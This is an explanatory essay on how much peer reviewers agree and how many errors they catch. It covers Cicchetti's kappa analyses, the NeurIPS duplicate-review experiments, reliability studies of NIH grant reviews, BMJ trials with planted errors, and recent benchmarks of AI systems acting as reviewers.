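|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/excellent | 5% | 53% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Accept as is | 7% | 65% | 53% | 0.27 |
| Accept with revision | 21% | 78% | 68% | 0.33 |
| Resubmit | 24% | 78% | 75% | 0.12 |
| Send to a specialty journal | 10% | 74% | 72% | 0.08 |
| Reject | 33% | 81% | 66% | 0.44 |

This is better evidence than the original gap, because the 0.44 for "reject" already accounts for how often reviewers used the label. The credits can also be converted into steps along the scale. When one reviewer chose "reject", the other was on average about one step away, compared with 1.7 steps expected by chance. When one chose "accept/excellent", the other was on average about 2.35 steps away, between "accept with revision" and "resubmit", compared with 3.3 steps expected by chance.

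The second reviewer's rating shifted slightly further when the first reviewer chose "excellent" (0.95 steps) than when the first chose "reject" (0.75 steps). But reviewers gave "excellent" only one time in 20 and "reject" one time in three. If they were equally good at recognising both, the shift should have been much larger for the rarer label. So an editor at this journal could probably learn more from an outright rejection than from the highest praise. The estimate for "excellent" rests on fewer than 90 recommendations, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

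The table gives much weaker support to the broader claim that reviewers agree more on negative verdicts. When Cicchetti reduced the same journal's six labels to two, he counted "resubmit" and "specialty journal" as rejections, and these two labels have the lowest kappas of all. Labels in the middle of a scale tend to have low agreement because an unsure reviewer can err in either direction, and "specialty journal" is partly a judgement about where a paper belongs. Even so, only the label at the rejecting end of the scale shows higher agreement. When it is merged with its two neighbours, kappa falls to 0.26, the same as for acceptance.

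Cicchetti also argued that the same kappa can occur with very different levels of raw agreement, only some of them useful in practice. He and his colleagues therefore required at least 70% raw agreement and a chance-corrected kappa of at least 0.40. Only "reject" met both requirements at the medical journal. The same was true at *American Psychologist*, where "reject" had 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.52.

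The 70% requirement makes the result depend on the base rate again. A verdict that reviewers give 65% of the time reaches 70% agreement with a kappa of only 0.14, as rejection did at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, while a verdict they give 35% of the time needs a kappa of 0.54. An editor might still care about raw agreement, because after one negative review a second is more likely than not, but where reviewers reject 65% of papers, the editor could have predicted that without reading the first. At the medical journal, the requirement makes no difference because none of the other labels reaches a kappa of 0.40.

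In his commentary on Cicchetti, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal tried another way to avoid the two-category problem, by going back to the four original labels at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. The reviewers' choices between the two favourable labels had a correlation of −0.02, and their choices between the two unfavourable ones had a correlation of 0.11. Rosenthal pointed out that this difference, though consistent with Cicchetti's claim, is small. With about 200 manuscripts on one side and 600 on the other, it could easily be sampling error. Later experiments at NeurIPS, an AI conference where two committees reviewed some of the same papers, are a more direct test of whether reviewers sort the weakest papers better than the strongest.

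### Agreeing to reject without agreeing why

Even if reviewers do agree more on outright rejection, as the medical journal's figures suggest, they might not agree about any particular fault. Ana and Ben, for example, both sent back the street-lamp report, but for different reasons.

Suppose a paper has ten serious faults, each enough to justify rejection, and each of two reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing each fault. Both will reject the paper about 80% of the time, but they will notice a fault in common only about a third of the time, so most of their joint rejections will have no shared reason. Lee similarly suggests that some papers may not be significant, sound or novel in any respect. Reviewers who each care about something different will all reject such a paper. Rejection for different reasons would also fit Fiske and Fogg's finding that two reviewers of the same manuscript seldom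 make the same criticism.

Conversely, two reviewers can make similar comments about a paper and then give opposite recommendations. Fred Delcomyn, a biologist who also commented on Cicchetti, repeats this observation from the survey. Anyone comparing only the two reviewers' verdicts would count them as disagreeing, although they agree about what is wrong with the paper.

Sometimes reviewers share a reason that isn't a fault in the work. In an experiment that Cicchetti describes, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 guest reviewers manuscripts with the same introduction and methods but different results. Reviewers usually recommended acceptance with moderate revisions when the results supported the field's dominant hypothesis, and rejection when the results were mixed. They also marked the methods up or down to suit. Ratings of the methods had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of whether the paper deserved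 publication, even though every reviewer had read the same methods section. Two reviewers who both rejected the mixed version and both blamed its methods would look like strong evidence for agreement on faults, yet other reviewers were content with those same methods when they liked the results. (Reviewers' agreement with one another about the methods was just 0.03, but that is less damning than it sounds. With identical methods in every manuscript, there were no real differences for them to agree on.)

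Cicchetti also cites Peters and Ceci (1982), who resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. Of the 18 people who judged the rest, 16 recommended rejection. Cicchetti took this as consistent with reviewers agreeing more easily on rejection. The agreement is high, but the same articles had already passed review. Either the earlier reviewers missed serious faults or the new ones were reacting to something else, such as the institutions. In his commentary on Cicchetti, John Bailar distrusts the study and says he wrote to ask how Peters and Ceci had picked the 12 articles but never got a reply.

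Reviewers can reject work without finding a fault in it. Kiesler, another commentator on Cicchetti, observed that a grant proposal to the US National Institute of Mental Health then needed an average score of about 1.25 to be funded, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 2 was labelled "very good", but experienced reviewers knew that giving one meant voting against funding. So two of them could agree to reject a proposal that both thought was very good.

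## Do reviewers separate bad work from good better than good from excellent?

Reviewers probably separate weak work from good work somewhat more consistently than they separate good work from excellent work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because poor works often vary more than strong ones, and a varied set is easier to rank. If people spot failures more reliably than they rank quality, reviewers should agree most at the bottom of the scale. One sign of this is that reviewers for the medical journal in Cicchetti's survey recognised outright rejects better than excellent papers.

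### How much reviewers agree overall

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer, measured as a correlation, was 0.34. Studies that reported kappa instead averaged 0.17. These two figures are closer than they seem, because a correlation of 0.34 becomes a kappa of about 0.22 when reviewers only sort papers into a better and a worse half.

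Even 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to find lower reliability, and the average falls to 0.23 under a method that gives them more weight. Bornmann and colleagues concluded that studies reporting high agreement are less trustworthy than those reporting low agreement.

Grant reviewers do about as well. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65.

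An average like 0.34 doesn't show at which levels of quality reviewers agree. They might all recognise the worst tenth of papers and guess about the rest, or they might agree mildly at every level. To find out, researchers need two independent verdicts on each work, across the full range of quality.

### Two committees for the same papers

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results of the first experiment, run in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. The organisers of each experiment wrote the paper on it.

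| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| The committees split | 43 | 203 |
| **Total** | 166 | 882 |
| **Kappa** | 0.33 | 0.35 |

(The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, the 2021 kappa is 0.31.)

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But a paper rejected by one committee in 2021 had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. This difference is the base-rate effect again, because committees that accept 23% of papers with a kappa of 0.35 will agree on 49% of acceptances and 85% of rejections.

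In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper that the other liked, it could rarely point to a decisive fault. The organisers accepted any duplicated paper that one committee wanted, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They turned down only four papers on that ground. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

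Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers who had handled split papers the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the senior reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. Some splits did arise because one committee had noticed a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. (The committees also rarely flagged the same papers for ethics review.)

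The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and at just under 0.6 in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from all the 2014 scores that, after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores reflects a view of the paper that other reviewers share, and the other half reflects personal opinion. But if that were true of reviewers in general, the average scores of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies that reviewers from different committees share only about 29% of the variation, close to the average for journals.

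The most likely reason for the mismatch is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and read one another's comments, which brings their scores closer together than those of reviewers who have no contact. Cortes and Lawrence also used the half-and-half estimate in a simulation, which predicted that a second committee would accept about 62% of the papers the first one accepted. The actual figure was about 50%. They thought sampling error could explain the gap, which was reasonable with only 43 accepted papers. That explanation is less convincing now that the figure was also about 50% for the 2021 committees, which each accepted about 200 papers.

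### The top three per cent

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked what would happen if the conference were stricter or more lenient. Reviewers had marked some papers as borderline and recommended a few of the best for oral presentations or "spotlights", so the researchers could raise or lower the threshold for acceptance. At each threshold, they compared the number of split papers with the number that random decisions would produce. At the actual acceptance rate, there were 35% fewer splits than chance. (This percentage equals kappa, apart from rounding.) When they counted only orals and spotlights as accepted, there were just 8% fewer. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

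Kappa falls towards both ends of the scale even when reviewers are equally good at every level, so a low kappa for the top papers doesn't show that reviewers are worse at picking out the best papers than at telling passable ones from poor ones. Suppose each committee's impression of a paper is its true quality plus an error, and the errors are equally large for good and bad papers. Committees will mostly disagree about papers near the acceptance cutoff. If the cutoff is in the middle of the range, many papers are far above or below it, but if only the top 3% are accepted, most of those papers are just above it and a small error is enough to reject them.

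The last column of the table shows the results expected if quality and errors both follow bell curves and the two committees' impressions have a correlation of 0.56. That correlation reproduces the actual result of 35%.

| Papers counted as accepted | Share of papers | Fewer splits than chance | Expected with equal errors at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 8% | 21% |
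| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 25% | 32% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 35% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejects | 34.4% | 35% | 37% |

Equal errors would therefore account for about half of the fall from 35% to 8%. They would also produce the same 21% if the committees had tried to identify the worst 3% of papers.

The rest of the fall could be luck. With equal errors, the two lists of top papers should have had about six papers in common, and an overlap of three or fewer would happen about one time in eight. The senior reviewers and organisers who picked the orals and spotlights also considered more than quality, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience. The figures are some evidence that reviewers are worse at the top, but they are a poor test of it, especially since the recommendations had only one category for rejected papers and the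 committees weren't asked to name the very worst.

Ranking good papers seems to be hard even for people who know them thoroughly. In a related 2021 survey, co-authors who had submitted several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They would have disagreed half the time by guessing.

### Did the scores predict citations?

Agreement between committees doesn't show whether either was right, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers in the seven years since the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale, so that a few famous papers didn't dominate). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewing at the conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

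The difference between 0.05 and 0.22 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but part of it comes from range restriction. Nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, so their scores varied less, which tends to weaken the correlation with citations. If papers had been accepted strictly by score, the accepted papers' scores would have been about two-thirds as spread out as those of the rejected papers. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would then correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is still lower, but each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the remaining gap could be chance.

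Where the papers were published may also explain some of it. Every accepted paper appeared at the same prestigious conference. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 came out in other conferences or journals, and the rest stayed online as preprints or standalone files. If papers with better scores tended to appear in better venues, they would have gained more readers and citations for that reason alone. Cortes and Lawrence found no trace of another 584 rejected papers. Many of those were probably weak, and including them might have raised the correlation.

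Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. They reflect influence on other researchers, so they miss a paper's use in industry or public policy, and a sound paper on an unfashionable problem may get very few. The conference had told reviewers to score quality separately from likely impact. Their impact ratings correlated with the accepted papers' citations at 0.16, which is weak but higher than the correlation for quality scores. The best predictor was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

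The correlation is weak even among the rejected papers, at 0.22. One rejected paper has since gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### Grant proposals that all won funding

The best-known evidence that reviewers can't tell good from excellent comes from a re-enactment of grant reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had scientists critique and score 25 real proposals as they would for the NIH. All 25 had won funding. UW–Madison, where the team worked, described those that succeeded at the first attempt as "excellent" and those that needed revision first as "good".

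The reviewers' scores showed no agreement. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

The researchers then recorded the number and type of strengths and weaknesses in each reviewer's written critiques. Reviewers did not agree in these critiques either. If faults were easier to agree on than merit, reviewers should have listed similar weaknesses and differed only over the score.

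Reviewers also disagreed about how much a weakness should affect a score. According to a member of the team quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. For instance, on the NIH scale from 1 (best) to 9, Ana might give every proposal with three weaknesses a 2, while Ben gives every such proposal a 4. Their scores would differ even if they listed the same weaknesses. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because three trivial weaknesses should affect a score less than three serious ones, and a count doesn't reflect how serious they are.

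Discussion doesn't solve the problem. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) summarises related work with 25 proposals and four mock panels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 for reviewers' initial scores. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between the panels' final scores was slightly worse than chance, at −0.05. Each panel had settled on its own view of the proposals. Panels that spent longer discussing how to use the scale converged more, but four panels are far too few to establish a link.

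### Why a sample of good work gives a reliability near zero

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that the zero is roughly what we should expect from a sample of successful proposals. They are replying to writers who cited it as proof that grant reviewing is completely arbitrary. They estimate that the 25 proposals came from about the top 18% of submissions. This is another case of range restriction, in which reliability falls because the works are nearly equal, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

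Erosheva and colleagues analysed initial scores for two full sets of proposals, from the weakest to the strongest. One was a random sample of 2,076 NIH proposals, and the other was 72 proposals reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 in the first set and 0.37 in the second. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of just over 0.6 in both.

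The researchers then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated reliability as they included more of the ranking. Starting from the top, the estimate stayed at or near zero until they had included about 70% of the proposals. Starting from the bottom, it began to rise after about 45%. They took this as a sign that reviewers are better at telling weak proposals apart than strong ones.

Most of those zeros come from the method. The researchers used the same scores to pick the proposals and to measure agreement about them. The standard estimate of real differences between proposals is:

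variance between proposals = variance of their average scores − (variance within proposals / number of reviewers)

Suppose three reviewers score each proposal, the total variance of a single score is 1, and the true reliability is 0.34 at every level of quality. The variance within proposals is then 0.66, and the variance of the average scores is 0.34 + 0.66/3 = 0.56. Across the full set, the formula correctly gives 0.56 − 0.22 = 0.34.

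Keeping only the half of the proposals with the best averages narrows the spread of those averages, and on a bell curve their variance drops to 0.20. Reviewers still disagree about each proposal as much as before, so the formula gives 0.20 − 0.22, which is negative, and the software reports a reliability of 0. Selecting the best half by true quality instead would give a reliability of about 0.16.

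The same thing happens with the worst half. In this example, the estimate stays at zero until the subset includes about 55% of the proposals, whether it starts from the best or the worst. The zeros in the real data are therefore unsurprising, but the difference between 70% and 45% still needs explaining.

Skewed scores could explain it. If most proposals are decent and a minority range from slightly bad to very bad, the weak ones will be further apart. Three strong proposals might deserve scores of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and three weak ones 4, 6 and 8. A reviewer who is typically off by one point will often put the strong three in the wrong order but seldom the weak three. The scale may add to this, because reviewers in both sets gave some proposals the best possible score, and they had no way to show that one of those proposals was better than another. Reviewers would then separate weak proposals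 more reliably than strong ones without being any better at judging weakness.

Erosheva and colleagues suggest another reason, that reviewers were scoring each proposal against all possible submissions and so may have concentrated on separating the worst from the rest. Reviewers might make finer distinctions among the best proposals if asked to compare only those. A cleaner test of the asymmetry would sort proposals by one reviewer's score and then measure how well two other reviewers agree at each score level.

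Pier and colleagues' proposals avoid the circular selection because NIH reviewers had already chosen them. If reviewers were equally good at judging proposals of every quality, choosing the top 18% this way would lower reliability from 0.34 to between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on how accurately the NIH chose. The study's estimate of 0 is below that range, but its confidence interval reaches 0.14, so the study neither confirms nor rules out that reviewers have particular trouble telling good proposals apart.

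### A wider range of proposals

A larger experiment included proposals that had failed. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. Half had won funding at the first attempt. The others were the original, unsuccessful versions of proposals that won funding after revision. The NIH's reviewers had given the first group an average score of 1.9 and the second an average of 3.9, so the two groups should have been fairly easy to tell apart. About 26 people reviewed each proposal, compared with about three in most studies.

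The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. It would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the low reliability here than in Pier and colleagues' study, so this is better evidence that reviewers struggle to sort proposals in the upper and middle parts of the range. It still can't show that they do better at the bottom, because every proposal was good enough to win funding after revision. The original two-point gap may also have been partly luck, in which case the proposals were more alike than their first scores suggested.

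When reviewers scored separate criteria, they agreed most about the investigator. The average of three reviewers' scores on that criterion had a reliability of 0.35 for ranking proposals. They agreed least about the significance of the research, where it would take 17 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agreed more about the investigator because they could count publications and past grants. If so, they agreed because they had something definite to check, which in this case was mostly a strength. Forscher and colleagues add that such counts can be reliable without being a valid measure of merit.

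The written critiques provided no evidence that criticism is more consistent than praise. The researchers counted words in nine categories, including positive words such as "convincing" and negative ones such as "deficient". For every category, the reliability of three critiques was close to zero, and reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 critiques. But counting words is a crude method, because two reviewers can describe the same fault in different words or use "deficient" to describe different faults.

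### Small gaps and high reliability are different things

Whether reviewers seem to agree more about weak work can depend on how researchers measure agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compares the scores that pairs of grant reviewers gave applications, from 1 (best) to 5. With a hypothetical funding line at 2.0, pairs agreed on which side of the line an application fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Yet their scores differed more on the poorer applications.

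Neither result is strong evidence about reviewers' skill. If the percentages are like Cicchetti's, reviewers placed about 22% of applications above the funding line, and kappa is about 0.15 for both verdicts. Scores differ less for strong applications because fundable scores run only from 1.0 to 1.9, while the others run from 2.0 to 5.0. Two reviewers who give a weak application a 3 and a 4 are a point apart but agree that it shouldn't be funded.

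Hesselberg and colleagues found a similar contrast between two of the Norwegian funders they studied. On a seven-point scale, a review differed from the average for its application by 1.00 point at the Kavli Trust and 0.54 at the Dam Foundation. But single-review reliability was higher at Kavli, at 0.26 against 0.18. Kavli's scores were about twice as spread out, so its reviewers could disagree more about each application and still distinguish better between applications.

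### What happens when researchers add the weaknesses

The studies so far compare works that were already good or bad, and those works also differ in many other ways. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* comes closer to a controlled test, because reviewers scored descriptions of proposals, some with deliberate weaknesses in the research plan, the investigator or both.

Reviewers agreed less about the weakened proposals. For the criteria that the researchers had weakened, the share of reviewers who gave the most common score was half what it was for the strong version. We would expect the opposite if seeing the same faults made reviewers agree more. The scale may partly explain this, since reviewers who see nothing wrong can all give a score near the top, while those who see a weakness have to decide how many points to take off. The weaknesses also seem to have lowered scores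 for significance, innovation and environment, although the researchers had not changed the descriptions of these.

However, when the same reviewers rescored the proposals two weeks later, they scored the weakened criteria more consistently than the same criteria in the strong version. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* suggests that reviewers may remember weaknesses better than strengths. This fits Pier and colleagues' finding that a reviewer's penalty for a weakness is fairly stable but differs from other reviewers' penalties.

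## How many of a paper's errors do reviewers find, and do they find the same ones?

A typical reviewer reports between a quarter and a third of the serious errors that researchers plant in a paper, and two reviewers often report different ones. People are much better at confirming factual errors someone else has pointed out, though they still disagree about how much those errors matter.

The conference and grant experiments could not measure what share of faults reviewers find, because nobody knew how many faults the papers and proposals contained. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors to a paper, called *seeded faults*, and counting how many each reviewer finds.

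### Planted errors at medical journals

The BMJ, a general medical journal, tested how many errors 607 of its reviewers would find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials concerned medical records and communication, which reviewers from any part of medicine could follow. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*).

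Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to its groups, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

These figures count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who took part in a study of this kind, says she sent a quick paragraph that was enough to get the paper rejected and went back to work, and she is sure that many others did the same. This probably lowered the counts somewhat. But the reviewers with a reason to stop early were the ones recommending rejection, and they reported more errors than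 the rest. Stopping early cannot explain why reviewers who were willing to see the paper published reported so few.

Earlier trials found similar rates. Fiona Godlee added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and the 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the count. One group did not know it was in a study and did about as badly as the others, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low counts. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal a paper on an invented drug trial, with ten major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%.

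The BMJ trial mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. Some attended a one-day workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers reported an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. About six months later the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71 respectively, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Training affected verdicts more noticeably, with 92% of the self-taught group recommending rejection of the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group.

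Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises ten trials of training, only one of which provided evidence on error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. This trial is almost certainly the BMJ trial, since the figures match those for its third paper, so the review adds no independent support for even this small benefit.

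### Real errors, and readers told to look for them

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures of a published heart-failure study for discrepancies, meaning statements that cannot both be true. This was their only task, whereas journal reviewers have many others. The heart-failure paper had at least 39 discrepancies. One table reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3.

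Readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% of readers found none. Experience and time helped only a little. People who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes on the task, the median time, found 11.5%. Cole and colleagues had studied the paper closely beforehand, but their readers still found two discrepancies the team had missed.

Nobody could reasonably dispute that 1,546 minus 1,539 is 7. If shared rules were enough to make people's lists of faults agree, these readers should have produced similar lists. Their results fit the attention explanation much better, because they mostly failed to notice errors that they would have accepted at once. (Some weren't really looking. Only 30% later described searching for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, and many said that they had been reading the results for possible conclusions.)

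### How much should two lists overlap?

Reviewers of the first BMJ paper found 2.58 of the nine errors, or 28.7%. Suppose that every error is equally hard to spot and that reviewers search independently. Then, on average:

errors that two reviewers both find = 9 × 0.287² = 0.7

errors that at least one of two finds = 9 × (1 − 0.713²) = 4.4

errors that at least one of five finds = 9 × (1 − 0.713⁵) = 7.3

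A reviewer has a 0.713 chance of missing a given error. About 46% of pairs of reviewers would find no major error in common, even though most reviewers recommended rejecting the paper.

But some errors are harder to spot than others. In Cole and colleagues' study, 18% of readers found the most obvious discrepancy, while none of the 260 noticed that the paper implied that a patient had an impossible negative score on a heart-failure scale. The next table keeps the average at 2.58 errors found per reviewer but varies how hard the errors are to find. The second column has three easy errors and six hard ones, and the third has three errors that no reviewer finds.

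| Average number of errors, out of nine | All equal (29% chance each) | Three easy (60%), six hard (13%) | Six findable (43%), three invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer finds | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Two reviewers both find | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| At least one of two finds | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| At least one of five finds | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| At least one of twenty finds | 9.0 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| **Agreement between two lists** | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

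When some errors are harder to find than others, reviewers agree more, partly because they miss the same errors, but they find fewer errors as a group. Five reviewers with agreement of 0.46 would together miss three errors, while five with agreement of 0.29 would miss fewer than two. An editor comparing the agreement scores might still think the first group more dependable.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes a standard deviation of 1.9 around the BMJ average of 2.58. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, so some reviewers must be considerably better than others. If the editor picks reviewers at random, this does not change the averages in the table, because strong reviewers make up for weak ones. An editor who knows which reviewers are good can beat those averages.

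Real reviews overlap about as little as the first column predicts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the published reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, into separate criticisms. Only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. For 44%, the other reviewer had at least criticised the same part of the paper. These figures are estimates because an AI system did the matching, although the researchers had first tested it against pairs that people had labelled. The criticisms counted also include suggestions and matters of taste, which a second reviewer might have noticed and decided not to raise.

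### Ethics flags at NeurIPS

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for possible ethical problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If we count all 882 duplicated papers, we would expect the committees to share about 0.6 flags by chance. Kappa for their agreement on flags is 0.11, compared with 0.35 for accepting or rejecting the same papers. At first sight, the committees agreed much less about a specific kind of fault than about overall quality.

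Part of that gap comes from how rare the flags were. If two committees agree enough to produce a kappa of 0.35 on acceptance, the same level of agreement would produce a kappa of only about 0.2 on a verdict given to 2% or 3% of papers. That corresponds to about five shared flags, and chance would reduce the number to three or fewer about one time in four. The selection of papers for oral presentations and spotlights is a better comparison because it was almost as rare. Its kappa was 0.08, so the committees agreed about as little on which papers raised ethical concerns as on which were the best.

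Beygelzimer and colleagues blame the low overlap on reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag. Reviewers who flagged a paper were also only asking someone else to look at it. Clearer instructions might have raised agreement, but would not have helped a reviewer who never thought about ethics while reading the paper.

### Searching with AI

Several groups have recently repeated the seeded-fault experiments with AI systems as the reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Running the same model again did not turn up more errors, but all the systems together caught 93.

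If the 11 systems that Litvak ranks had missed errors independently, together they would have found practically all 100. They missed seven, which suggests that they share blind spots, as in the last column of the table. All seven were omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system detected the omission. The missing maintenance costs in the street-lamp report are the same kind of error. Unlike a wrong total, a missing cost isn't on the page, so a reader has to think of it to notice that it is absent.

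Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, ranging from subtle to blatant. The best AI systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Systems generally caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. In astrophysics, misrepresented citations were the hardest to catch. A system that retrieved and read the cited papers found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the issues raised on copies without planted errors were false alarms.

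The papers and errors in these two tests differed from the BMJ's, and no human reviewers took either test, so comparing these rates with the BMJ's 29% doesn't show that AI systems find more than twice as many errors as people do. Most of the models date from the first half of 2026, so the rates are probably too low for current systems.

Reviewers' instructions also affect how many errors they find. *ProReviewer (2026)* tested systems that write complete reviews, using 115 papers with one planted error each. Its own system mentioned the error in 27% of cases, and three others in 15% to 21%. Sometimes its system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. *FLAWS (2025)* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors. Human reviewers might improve too, although the people in Cole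 and colleagues' study were asked for errors and still missed nearly all of them.

AI reviewers may also be more alike than human ones. Kim and colleagues had three AI systems review their 82 papers, then compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviews came from AI systems, and about 3% when both came from people. Some of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging four criticisms to the human reviews' nine. If two reviews made exactly the same criticisms, 25% of the pairs would match with four criticisms each, but only 11% with nine each. Even allowing for that, the AI reviews overlapped much more. But a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost exactly the same share as a second human did, so adding one AI system to a human panel reduces variety very little.

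### Agreeing about errors that someone has named

In the BMJ trial, agreement among the people who judged the reviews was clearly higher for counting errors than for rating quality. Two researchers checked each review against a list of the planted errors and counted how many it mentioned, while two editors rated the same reviews for quality. The intraclass correlation was 0.91 for the error counts and 0.65 for the quality ratings. Both figures are the same type of statistic, but different people did the two tasks, and two researchers could reach the same count by crediting different errors.

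People can also confirm errors that earlier reviewers let through. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. In 60 papers that had already passed peer review, the system flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human experts confirmed 263 of them (83%). Most were minor, so the original reviewers may have noticed some without mentioning them. The system may also have missed others, since it found only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers planted in other papers.

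Bianchi and colleagues also compared which of the 263 mistakes the AI system and human experts considered substantive. The AI system chose 76 and the experts 86, with 62 in common. The kappa of 0.66 is high for a judgement of severity, but it measures agreement between people and one AI system. The researchers had also defined a substantive mistake fairly precisely, as one that could change results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

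Even planted errors can be open to dispute. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, audited 40 of the errors they had inserted into papers. They judged 33 to be valid errors, five to be ambiguous, and two not to be errors.

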